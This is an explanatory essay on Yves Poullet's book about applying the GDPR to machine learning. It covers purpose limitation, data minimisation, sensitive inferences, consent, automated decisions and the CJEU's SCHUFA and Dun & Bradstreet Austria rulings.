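# Yves Poullet's "Le RGPD face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle": can the GDPR govern machine learning?

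## What is the book, and why does it treat machine learning as a special case?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in French RGPD) is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Machine learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), builds a system by fitting a statistical model to examples instead of relying on hand-written rules. In *Le RGPD face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The GDPR facing the challenges of artificial intelligence", 2020), the Belgian legal scholar Yves Poullet asks whether the GDPR can adequately govern machine learning.

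Larcier published the book in Brussels, in the series of CRIDS, a research centre on information, law and society at the University of Namur. It has 166 pages and two parts. The short first part describes AI, its uses and the parties who build and run it. The longer second part applies the GDPR's provisions to machine learning and identifies their merits and gaps. An annex comments on the proposed European Parliament resolution on the ethics of AI, which the Parliament adopted in October 2020. The book could not cover the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, because the European Commission did not propose it until April 2021.

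Poullet is an emeritus professor of law at Namur and was a member of the Belgian data protection authority when the book came out. He had already expressed doubts about the GDPR in *Avant-propos* (2018), the foreword to a commentary on the regulation, where he granted the drafters good intentions and asked whether the result was appropriate. He and the computer scientist Benoît Frénay then wrote *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2020), a Council of Europe report first drafted in November 2019. Frénay wrote the technical half and Poullet the legal half.

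Four texts describe the book's argument. The library record gives its table of contents and the publisher's summary. *Book Comment*, Ljupcho Grozdanovski's 2022 review in the *Common Market Law Review*, gives page references to the book. Poullet returned to the subject in two later papers, *L'IA, un défi pour nos législations vie privée* (2021) and *Cinq ans après* (2021), which refer readers to the book for a fuller treatment. A point that appears only in these papers may be a later refinement.

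### The law in brief

When a bank decides whether to grant a loan, the applicant's income, address and repayment history are personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The applicant is the data subject. The bank is the controller, because it decides why and how to process the data, and it bears most of the GDPR's duties. A company that stores or analyses the files on the bank's behalf is a processor and has fewer duties. Two organisations can also be joint controllers. In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online clothes shop could share responsibility with Facebook for the visitor data that the shop's embedded "Like" button collected and passed on.

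A person can be "identifiable" without being named. Poullet gives the example of a shopper who carries a radio tag through a supermarket. The shop may never learn who the shopper is, but it can follow the tag down the aisles and connect it to earlier purchases. In his reading, the test for identifiability is gradually shifting from civil identity to the ability to single out one individual.

Article 5 lays down the principles for all processing of personal data. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. The controller must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation), and may process only the data necessary for them (data minimisation). It must keep the data accurate and secure, delete them or strip them of identifiers when it no longer needs them, and be able to demonstrate that it does all this. Article 6 adds that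 every processing operation needs one of six legal bases:

- the data subject's consent;
- necessity for a contract with the data subject;
- a legal obligation;
- the protection of someone's vital interests;
- a task in the public interest;
- a legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's rights outweigh it.

The GDPR has a separate term, profiling, for the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Credit scoring is profiling whether or not the software learns. One consequence, Poullet argues, is that a controller who adopts machine learning for a purpose it already pursued does not begin a new processing operation. His example is a tax administration that has always looked for fraud and now has better tools. Taxpayers may learn of the change only when they request access to their data or receive a decision. If the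 system poses a high risk, Article 35 requires a written analysis of the risks, called an impact assessment, but this is internal and does not by itself inform the public. The reason for treating machine learning as a special case therefore has to come from how it works.

### One loan application, scored two ways

Poullet explains the difference through credit scoring. In a traditional expert system, specialists decide in advance which facts bear on a person's solvency and how much weight each deserves. The program checks which facts are present and applies the weights. In its simplest form the calculation is a sum:

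score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a fact about the applicant, and each w is a weight that the specialists chose. Anyone who has the weights can see why an application failed and dispute whether three years in the same job should count for so much.

In a machine learning system, nobody chooses the weights. The bank supplies its past loan decisions and the circumstances of each, and the system looks for similarities between those cases and the new one. A refusal then rests on a statistical finding, roughly that the bank turned down most people with similar files.

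Frénay's half of the Council of Europe report shows the procedure with an estate agency that wants to predict what a property will sell for:

price = a × surface area + b × bedrooms + c × shops + d × pollution + e × age

At first, the agency does not know the values of a to e. Training is the search for values that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the prices of properties the agency has already sold. To predict the price of a new property, the agency puts that property's figures into the fitted formula. A model can predict a category in the same way, such as whether a customer is likely to leave for a competitor. According to the report, predicting categories is the more common use in profiling.

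The estate agency example also shows that Poullet's contrast is too sharp, because a fitted formula with five parameters is as easy to read as one an expert wrote. Models are opaque mostly because of their size and structure. Inception-v3, a Google image-recognition network that the report uses as an illustration, has 23,885,392 parameters. Engineers can inspect every calculation it performs, but there are far too many for a person to interpret. Saliency maps, which mark the areas of an image that influenced a decision, give only a vague idea, and researchers dispute their reliability. The report therefore describes a compromise between accuracy and transparency, guided mainly by the risk to the person. An unexplained music recommendation matters less than an unexplained refusal of credit. Medicine is harder, since a patient may be better off with an accurate model that nobody can explain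 than with a less accurate one that a doctor can.

Poullet also calls learned systems "probabilistic", which could mislead, because a trained scoring model will usually give the same applicant the same score every time. The term better describes how the score is justified. An expert gives weight to a factor because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it affects solvency, whereas a learned weight reflects a correlation between the factor and refusals in the bank's files. The machine in Poullet's example learns from past decisions, not past repayments, so it will reproduce the bank's habits, including its prejudices, even if they were a poor guide to who would repay.

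For a lawyer, the important loss is the stated profile, as Poullet describes in *Cinq ans après*. Older systems matched people to a stated profile, such as a list of the features of a likely fraudster, which a critic could read and object to before anyone applied it. In machine learning, the profile is only implicit in the decision.

Grozdanovski thought the book gave too little of this groundwork. He wanted more on the difficulty of defining AI, since academics and regulators agree so little on which technologies qualify, and on how to tell an automated device from an intelligent one. He also wanted an overview of how developers build a standard system, from labelling the examples to testing and validating the model. Without an account of those steps, he thought, readers could not properly see why self-learning systems are opaque and potentially harmful, and so why it is urgent to apply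 the GDPR to them.

*L'IA, un défi* corrects much of this. It uses the European Parliament resolution's definition of AI as a system, in software or in a device, that simulates intelligence by collecting and processing data, interpreting its environment and acting with some autonomy towards set goals. It describes how a neural network learns when its developers adjust the connections between its artificial neurons to reduce errors on examples. It also mentions a test period on the user's own data and later maintenance to correct biases. But the definition does little to solve Grozdanovski's first problem, because an expert system that reads a loan file and returns a verdict could arguably meet it. Poullet thinks "machine learning" is the better term, but keeps "AI" because everyone uses it.

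The paper mistakenly links opacity to a lack of supervision, so that the less supervised a system is, the more opaque and autonomous it becomes. In the Council of Europe report, supervised learning means learning from examples that come with the correct answer, which has no bearing on whether anyone can understand how the resulting model works. Inception-v3, for example, is opaque even though it learned from labelled images.

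### What institutions gain, and who bears the risk

According to Grozdanovski, the book credits AI with making digital infrastructure more secure and robust, processing data efficiently in business and government, and producing accurate decisions and predictions. The 2021 papers repeat the benefits of security and efficiency, with examples ranging from detecting cyberattacks to choosing job candidates. They add that the law pushes institutions towards these tools, for instance by requiring banks to know their customers or platforms to fight illegal copies.

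Grozdanovski and Poullet describe the third attraction differently. Grozdanovski reports accuracy, which can be measured. Poullet writes of "objectivation", the appearance of neutrality that a machine gives to a choice. That appearance can be used to end an argument, and Poullet treats it with suspicion. If an employer's system has compared thousands of CVs and analysed candidates' facial movements at interview, a rejected candidate would find it hard to argue with the result. The people in charge may come to accept the output almost automatically and use the machine's supposed virtues as an excuse for no longer deciding themselves.

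Some of the risks fall on individuals. A system can contain programming errors or drift from its initial model as new data come in. It can also carry bias from its training data, as happened with commercial face-recognition systems trained mainly on pictures of white men. It also takes facts out of context. In Poullet's example, a phone records its owner's visit to a pharmacy, and a system treats the visit as a sign of poor health, when the owner was collecting medicine for a sick neighbour. People who cannot see how a system evaluates them may adapt to the criteria they imagine it uses, for instance by avoiding the word "bomb" in private messages. An operator who can predict people's tastes and weaknesses can also use them to manipulate people through tailored advertising or political messages.

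Some of this also happens without machine learning. The Council of Europe report describes a recruitment filter that excludes anyone who took more than five years to finish a master's degree, and so rejects a candidate who lost two years to illness. A clerk following a written rule could do the same, but machine learning does it on a larger scale and makes the error harder to find.

Data protection law is less suited to the risks that Poullet calls collective. A system that marks a district as likely to produce criminals harms each resident, but it also harms the district as a whole, because people move away or refuse to settle there and the police watch it more closely. In his second example, an insurer uses driving or health data to calculate each customer's risk and price each policy accordingly. Careful drivers pay less, and the insurer can tell those who pay more that everyone should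 bear the cost of their own risk. Poullet acknowledges the appeal of that reply, but objects that insurance rests on pooling risks and that individual pricing, once widespread, affects everyone insured, including those who never agreed to it.

His third case is Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that obtained data from 87 million Facebook accounts and used them to profile users' political preferences. Poullet sees this as a danger to democracy as well as to the users. The evidence for that risk is stronger than the evidence for actual harm. Poullet himself writes that such systems reveal political preferences "or, in any case, claim to reveal" them, and the Council of Europe report concludes only that swaying voters in this way "may be possible".

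The three cases all rest on a feature of machine learning that also appeared in the loan example, where one applicant's score depends on the data of all the others. Poullet calls this an adventure in which big data bind people together, because a system makes decisions about one internet user by comparing that person with millions of others. The resulting groups may not be ones that anybody would recognise. He cites a 2016 report by the Belgian privacy commission on labels that attach to people who often have no link with one another, based on criteria that nobody could necessarily have foreseen. These people can hardly organise against a category they do not know they belong to. The GDPR gives rights to individual data subjects, and Poullet (2020) warned in *AI and Data Protection*, a set of slides for African data protection authorities, that this body of law and its regulators are "in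 principle not competent" to deal with the collective problems.

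## Can rules on purpose, minimal data and consent work for systems that learn?

The GDPR's rules on purpose, minimal data and consent all depend on the controller knowing what it will do with the data before it collects them. Poullet objects that in machine learning, the controller often collects the data first and then learns from the model what they are useful for. He still wants to keep the rules on purpose and minimal data, with strict readings and extra limits for particular sectors, but he has much less hope for consent.

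### New purposes for old data

Poullet gives two examples of how the purpose of using personal data can change along the way. In the first, a shop profiles its customers to choose whom to approach with an offer. As the system improves, the shop learns more about the people it has chosen, including signs of how much each wants a particular product, and starts offering them different prices. In the second, employers hold staff data for security, pay and everyday administration, but can also use it to calculate how profitable each employee is and set bonuses or promotions accordingly.

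Specialists would usually have to write new rules before an expert system could be put to a new use. Machine learning makes new uses easier, because a correlation between past purchases and present demand is as useful for setting prices as for selecting customers.

The GDPR allows some reuse. Under Article 6(4), a controller that has neither the person's consent nor a law permitting the new use must check whether it is compatible with the old one. The controller has to consider:

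- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, and in particular whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

The shop could argue that both uses concern sales to the same customers and that purchase records are fairly ordinary data. But customers who gave their details to receive a parcel would hardly expect the shop to use them to set a higher price next time, and some of them will pay more. Pseudonymisation would not help them much, because the shop still has to match each personal price to the right customer. The new use is incompatible on a strict reading, but it might be allowed on a loose one, since the article gives the factors no fixed weights and the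 shop makes the first assessment itself. Poullet expects controllers to invoke compatibility often, so he wants regulators to apply the strict reading.

He also expects legislators to rule out some purposes in advance. His example is a Belgian law of December 2020. For the insurance contracts it covers, insurers may not refuse applicants or charge them more because they decline to use a connected device that records their lifestyle or health.

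General-purpose models make the problem harder, because the developer of a large language model does not know what its customers will do with it. In *AI system development* (2026), the French data protection authority, the CNIL, says that the duty to define a purpose still applies but must be adapted to AI. It rejects some developers' view that the duty cannot apply to training. If the developer knows the eventual use, that use is the purpose of both development and deployment. If not, "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad a purpose. The developer must name the type of system, such as a language model or an image generator, and its technically feasible functions. Researchers may start with a vaguer purpose and refine it later. The CNIL (2024) had already separated systems with a known use from general-purpose ones in webinar slides.

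The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators coordinate, takes a similar position in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It expects developers to give details such as the type of model, its expected functions, and whether they plan to sell it or keep it for internal use. But the opinion does not cover Article 6(4), so it does not settle how strictly to read the compatibility test.

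The duty to define a purpose therefore still applies, but it does little to restrict the training of a general-purpose model. A model that can "summarise, translate and classify text" could be used to select customers, set prices or screen job applicants. Most of the restriction has to come when a company puts the model to a particular use, and the shop example then applies as before.

A developer's duties also depend on where the data came from. A company that wants to train on data it already holds, without having told people it would, must normally pass the compatibility test. A developer who downloads a public dataset has lighter duties. According to the CNIL, the developer should check that the source is documented, that the dataset does not obviously come from a crime or a leak, and that there is no glaring doubt about its lawfulness. The developer should also check whether the dataset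 contains sensitive data, but need not verify that the publisher met every obligation.

### The red car and the dog

To apply data minimisation, a controller has to work out from its purpose which data it needs and how long to keep them. Poullet doubts that anyone can do this for a system that finds its own correlations, and he illustrates the problem with an invented example. A tax administration searches its vast databases and finds that likely fraudsters head companies with 200 to 400 employees, drive a red car registered between certain years, have one child and a dog, take all-inclusive holidays in Mediterranean countries, and live in a particular type of neighbourhood in a town of more than 50,000 people.

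A tax inspector might well have asked about the size of the company, and perhaps about the holidays, which can suggest that someone spends more than they declare, but no inspector would have asked about the dog. To discover that dogs matter, the administration needs to know who owns one among honest taxpayers as well as fraudsters, since dog ownership points to fraud only if it is less common among honest taxpayers. So it has to collect the data before it can show that they were necessary.

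There is also a good chance that they were not. Suppose the administration holds thirty yes-or-no facts about each taxpayer. It can make about 38 million different profiles by choosing six of those facts and an answer to each. With that many profiles, some will fit the known fraudsters by chance. The administration can guard against this by testing the profile on cases it did not use for training. If including the dog does not improve the results on those cases, the administration has no further reason to keep that information. A controller can therefore test whether data is necessary, but only after collecting some.

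The CNIL's advice partly solves this problem. It recommends a small pilot study, possibly with invented or anonymised data. Anonymised records of past cases, unlike invented ones, could show whether dog ownership matters. The CNIL also asks developers to choose the technique that achieves a comparable result with the least personal data, so deep learning should not be the automatic choice. Very large training sets remain lawful if the developer considers beforehand which data are useful and collects only those.

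The EDPB likewise treats personal data as unnecessary if a model built without them would serve the purpose. It accepts that a developer may need some personal data to prevent bias, if preventing bias is part of the stated purpose and other data would not be enough. Developers can make these comparisons without knowing what the finished profile will look like, which answers part of Poullet's objection. But the comparisons do not settle whether a tax administration may look into people's pets.

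Pseudonymisation does not solve the problem either, because data about the dog would still be in the file under a code. Poullet turns instead to a draft Council of Europe recommendation that would limit profiling to the categories of data people can legitimately expect, given its purpose. Under that limit, the company's accounts could be used, data about the dog could not, and data about the holidays would be debatable.

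Poullet considers this limit useful but insufficient. He thinks some questions need answers sector by sector, from the legislator if necessary. These include how far an insurer may use customers' data to offer individual terms, how far a bank may profile its customers because the law requires it to know them, and whether an employer may use software that reads emotions to select staff.

In each of these cases, people may expect the practice and still have good reason to object to it. Expectations also follow habit, so if every insurer tracks driving, customers will come to expect it. The EDPB says that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself make a use reasonably expected, but it cannot stop people from getting used to a practice.

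### Sensitive facts from ordinary data

Article 9 prohibits processing information about health, political opinions, ethnic origin, religion, sex life and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. A learning system can infer such information from data that look harmless, for example an illness from search terms.

Poullet argues that Article 9 already covers these inferences. The French text refers to "le traitement des données à caractère personnel qui révèle" a sensitive fact. The verb *révèle* ("reveals") is singular, so its subject is the processing (*le traitement*), not the data. In the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, the verb was plural and referred to the data. On his reading, picking out every surname ending in "ski" to find people of Polish origin is sensitive processing, even though a surname is not itself sensitive.

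The grammar alone is weak support, because all language versions of an EU regulation have equal authority and the English phrase, "processing of personal data revealing", fits either reading. But the Court of Justice reached a similar result in August 2022, in Case C-184/20. The case came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law requires officials to declare their interests, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) explains. The published declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. Van Bael & Bellis report that the Court applied Article 9 to that name, though it is not sensitive by nature, because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

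The ruling supports Poullet's conclusion and goes further than his reasoning. In *Cinq ans après*, Poullet wanted to define sensitive data by their nature and by the purpose of the processing, but the Lithuanian authorities published the declarations to expose conflicts of interest, not to find out anyone's orientation. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, although it was only probable that the medicines were for the customer. The pharmacy visit in Poullet's example could therefore involve sensitive data even though the visitor was not ill.

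Such a wide reading causes trouble for anyone who trains a model on text from the web. The EDPB recalls that, under another part of the *Meta* ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary items together and cannot separate them at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Almost any large collection of web pages will contain such an item. One exception covers data that people have made public themselves, but only if they explicitly intended to do so, by a clear affirmative action.

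The CNIL advises developers to exclude sites such as health forums and to delete any irrelevant data they collect anyway. These steps reduce the harm, but deleting data later is hard to reconcile with a prohibition that applies from the moment of collection.

Extending Article 9 to more inferences also creates a difficulty for Poullet, because companies would need explicit consent more often, and he thinks people can rarely give it. Legitimate interest is not among the article's exceptions, and for many private companies explicit consent is the only realistic one.

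### Why consent fails, and what could replace it

Consent counts under the GDPR only if it is free, informed and specific. Poullet applies these conditions to the cookie banner, which opens with a statement of concern for the visitor's privacy and ends with an "I accept" button. Visitors can accept everything at once or work through tedious settings whose criteria they often cannot understand. If they refuse, they may lose access to the service, and Poullet regards the largest platforms as nearly necessary for social life.

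These problems apply to online tracking in general, but machine learning adds another, because nobody can foresee which correlations later decisions will be based on. A customer cannot specifically agree to a price based on a pattern that the shop has not yet found. Poullet concludes that the GDPR's conditions for consent are "completely illusory" in this setting.

One person's choice also affects other people. Poullet describes a "domino effect", in which someone who joins a social network strongly influences the choices of those close to them. Refusing consent does not fully protect a person, because a company can still judge them with a model it built from the data of people who consented.

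Poullet prefers two solutions. One is collective consent, which users' representatives would negotiate with the controller, as in consumer law, with or without the data protection authority as mediator. The other is to bar consent in principle, so the controller must rely on another legal basis, such as a contract or a legitimate interest.

Bargaining would give users more influence than clicking to consent, but it requires someone with a mandate to speak for them. A consumer association can plausibly represent the customers of a bank or a music service, but it is much harder to see who could represent people whom a model has grouped together for reasons they do not know.

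Failing these solutions, he would require companies to offer a service without profiling as the default. A music service can play the songs listeners choose without knowing their tastes, but it needs to know them to make recommendations, so the contract itself justifies profiling listeners who ask for recommendations. Listeners could also decide on each purpose separately, for instance by accepting advertisements for a favourite singer's new song but refusing to let the service pass their profile to anyone else.

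In *Cinq ans après*, Poullet would even let companies charge for the version without profiling. The fee would match the profit they could reasonably have expected from targeted advertising, though he wonders whether the authorities have the information to calculate it and the means to enforce it. A correctly calculated fee would still leave poorer people more exposed to profiling.

The reviewer describes the book's position differently, as a proposal that consent would "cease to be required" for automated processing. The 2021 papers would either replace individual consent with a collective agreement or stop companies from using consent as a justification. Consent is only one of the six legal bases, so if the law barred it, a company whose users had all clicked "I accept" would still have to show that it needed the data for a contract, or that it had an interest which the users' rights did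 not outweigh. That would be a stricter rule for companies that now rely on consent, although the reviewer's wording makes it sound as if they could stop asking and carry on.

### Does legitimate interest protect people less?

One objection to this plan is that legitimate interest gives people less control than consent does. A company that needs consent has to ask first, and people can refuse or later withdraw without giving a reason. If it relies on legitimate interest instead, it weighs its own interests against theirs and then goes ahead without asking. People can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their particular situation, but only if they know about the processing, and the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons.

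Poullet strengthens the objection by suggesting that AI's benefits could sometimes help justify the processing. He includes "objectivation" among these benefits, which is odd because it lets an appearance of neutrality count in the company's favour when he otherwise distrusts that appearance.

A company relying on legitimate interest must pass three steps set out by the EDPB, and getting people to click is not enough. First, the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. Second, the processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same end. Third, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Developing a chatbot or a fraud detector can pass the first step, but the other two depend on the case.

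In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the scale and impact of the processing and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. The legitimate interest test can therefore protect people who would have clicked "I accept" without reading, provided that a regulator or a court examines the company's reasoning.

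Consent is not a practical alternative for much of AI training. A developer who collects text from websites has no contact with the people mentioned in it, and the CNIL says obtaining consent is often impossible in such cases. Developers can restore some of the lost choice by letting people object without giving reasons before training starts, leaving enough time between collection and training for them to do so, and erasing their data from the training set on request. The timing matters because erasing data from the training set does not change a model that has already learned from them. The EDPB counts such safeguards in the developer's favour only when they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

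The objection has more force when a company trains on its own users' posts, because it could easily ask them for consent. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, which allows users to object but does not require their consent.

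EU governments now want to write this legal basis for developing and operating AI into the GDPR, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb (2026) says in *AI* that the change would create "massive loopholes".

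## What does the book say about automated decisions and the right to an explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR limits when a company can leave a decision about someone entirely to a computer, even if the company may lawfully process that person's data. Poullet, who discusses the article from page 109, finds many of its terms unclear and wants people to receive an explanation they can use to challenge the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since settled several of his questions in two cases about credit scores.

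### A refused loan under Article 22

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's online loan application within seconds. Article 22(1) gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

A refusal of credit does not change her legal rights, so her case depends on whether it affects her "similarly significantly". Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples. Losing access to work can also qualify. Duman (2026), in *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine*, links the fine to Uber's practice of deactivating drivers automatically, without human review.

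The word "solely" in Article 22 matters just as much. If a loan officer studies the application and makes up her own mind, the article does not apply. It should apply if she merely passes on the computer's answer, but the article does not specify how much thought she must give that answer before the decision counts as her own.

Even a fully automated refusal is lawful in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant;
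- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the applicant has explicitly consented.

A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on sensitive data, such as data about her health, the bank also needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

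### Wide exceptions and timid reviewers

Poullet argues that these exceptions will cover most AI systems. A lender can point to the contract, a website can ask for consent, and a public body can often find a law that authorises its work. Much depends on how strictly courts read "necessary". A bank that employed loan officers for decades can hardly claim that it needs software to lend, though it might claim this for small loans that it promises to pay out within a minute.

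He also notes that legitimate interest is missing from the list. This complicates his proposal to bar consent, because a company that switched to legitimate interest could lawfully process the data but could not fully automate a significant decision. To make such a decision, it would have to rely on a contract or a law, or involve a person.

A controller can try to escape Article 22 by saying that an employee checks every result, but Poullet thinks such checks are often illusory. An employee who overrules a supposedly objective and intelligent system may take the blame if the decision turns out badly, so few employees will dare to do it.

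The same difficulty arises when an applicant demands human intervention after a refusal. Poullet says that an employee who just repeats the computer's answer has not intervened, but he finds nothing in the article that shows when a reviewer is really able to question it. He mentions that Singapore's authorities seem to require staff who handle such challenges to understand machine learning and know the system concerned.

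His other main objection is that Article 22 protects only individuals. If a bank turns down an applicant because of her district, she can rely on the article because the bank has made a decision about her. But when software marks a district for closer policing, the residents cannot rely on Article 22, because nobody has made a decision about any one of them. Poullet thinks people deserve protection from this collective risk even more than from the individual one.

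### From informing to explaining

The applicant will probably want to know why the bank refused her. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among its safeguards, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation. A recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty by itself.

Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company must provide this information without being asked, usually before it has made any decision, so it can describe only how the system works in general. Article 15 lets people request the information, including after a refusal, but uses the same wording to describe what the company must provide.

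Lawyers could therefore read the duty narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the bank could tell every applicant that it looks at income, debts and payment history, and say nothing more to those it turns down. On the broad reading, it would have to tell this applicant how her own circumstances led to her refusal.

In *Cinq ans après*, Poullet raises a further problem with the word "logic". He writes that machine learning systems follow only statistical models, not a logic. If "logic" means a chain of reasons, a bank that uses a learned model has no such chain to disclose.

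Poullet proposes replacing the duty to inform with a duty to explain. The company would have to provide someone to meet the applicant and answer her questions. It would also have to give her enough information to understand how it reached the decision and to contest it. She could complain to the data protection authority and could also appeal within the company to someone with the authority to change the result.

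The draft Council of Europe recommendation on profiling, which Poullet helped to write, strengthens this internal appeal. Whoever hears it must have access to all the information about the profiling and the power to alter or cancel the decision. If there are signs of discrimination, the company must prove that none took place. It may invoke trade secrets only if disclosure would seriously damage them, and it must still give the person affected enough information to understand the decision.

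Poullet concludes on page 122 that more transparency requires better traceability of a system's decisions and common practices. For a loan, traceability would mean recording which data the model received, which version was running, what score it produced and what the staff did next. An appeal could hardly work without such a record. The record supports an explanation but can't replace one, because a file with two hundred entries and a score does not explain the decision to the applicant.

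### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to do so. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders and other businesses.

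According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), commonly known as *SCHUFA*, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the company SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

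If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from anyone able to give one. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed that it had not made a decision. The lender had made a decision but generally would not know how the score was calculated.

The Court avoided this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It found the word "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability, and the parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the effect on OQ was significant. Calculating a score therefore counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with the person.

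The Court also held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle. A company can be in breach of it even if the person concerned never objects.

This settles some of Poullet's doubts about what counts as a decision and when its effect is significant. It also avoids the problem of the timid reviewer in one common situation, because if SCHUFA's score is already the decision, it matters much less whether a bank clerk would have dared to depart from it.

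But the Court's reasoning depended on there being three parties. A bank that builds its own model and has a clerk approve each result can still argue that the clerk decides. A legal commentary on Mondaq answers that the clerk's involvement must rest on real reflection. That is a sensible test, but a rejected applicant would find it hard to prove that the clerk failed it. The ruling also leaves open how far a lender can rely on a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

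*SCHUFA* suggests that Poullet is somewhat too pessimistic about the exceptions. The German court found only one national provision that might authorise the scoring, and doubted that it was valid for this purpose because it regulates the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left this point to the German court, but made clear that SCHUFA would be breaking the law if no exception applied. It added that any law authorising such decisions must give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the result. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the German court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's refusal.

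Poullet's objection about groups still applies after the Court's ruling. SCHUFA predicts a person's behaviour by placing them among people with similar characteristics. Article 22 now covers this method when it produces one person's score, but gives the group no rights of its own. The Court also did not rule on trade secrets, although OQ complained partly because of SCHUFA's secrecy.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

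In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, and the agency went to court, relying on trade secrecy.

The agency lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The agency gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what information the agency had to give her.

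In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. The Court reasoned, much as Poullet does, that people cannot usefully express their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the information they receive must enable them to do both. It used recital 71 to interpret the binding text, so it did not need the recital to create a duty.

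The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A general description of the kind of data it uses is not enough. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had shown her, it also had to explain the difference.

The judgment also resolves Poullet's difficulty with the word "logic". The CJEU compared the language versions of Article 15 and noted that the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". It concluded that the term can cover many kinds of logic, which leaves room for a statistical one. Complexity does not release a company from the duty to explain, and the company cannot fulfil that duty by sending the customer a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step.

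An expert appointed by the Vienna court had asked for much fuller disclosure, including the formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The CJEU suggested a simpler method, which the Vienna court could find sufficient: the agency would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

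A company can tell a person what would have changed its decision without explaining how its model works internally. Suppose a lender requires a 70 per cent chance of repayment and its model gives an applicant 66. The lender changes one fact at a time and runs the model again. With €200 more income a month she reaches 68 per cent, and with three more years at the same address she reaches 72. The lender can tell her that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address three years longer.

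She would then know what to dispute, which is more than most applicants learn today. But she still would not know why people who have recently moved receive lower scores. The reason may be that the bank used to turn them down. The lender also chooses which changes to report, and may prefer the ones that sound reasonable. This kind of explanation helps applicants correct an error or improve a later application, but it helps much less with finding discrimination, which usually shows only when someone compares many applicants.

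The Court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake. This protection is slightly weaker than in the Council of Europe draft, because the Court did not guarantee that the person would always receive enough information to understand the decision. It said only that the weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information.

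German courts are still arguing about how much SCHUFA must reveal. Janal (2026) wrote about four such cases in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* ("The principle of ineffectiveness in German SCHUFA case law"), shortly before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, was due to rule on them in October 2026.

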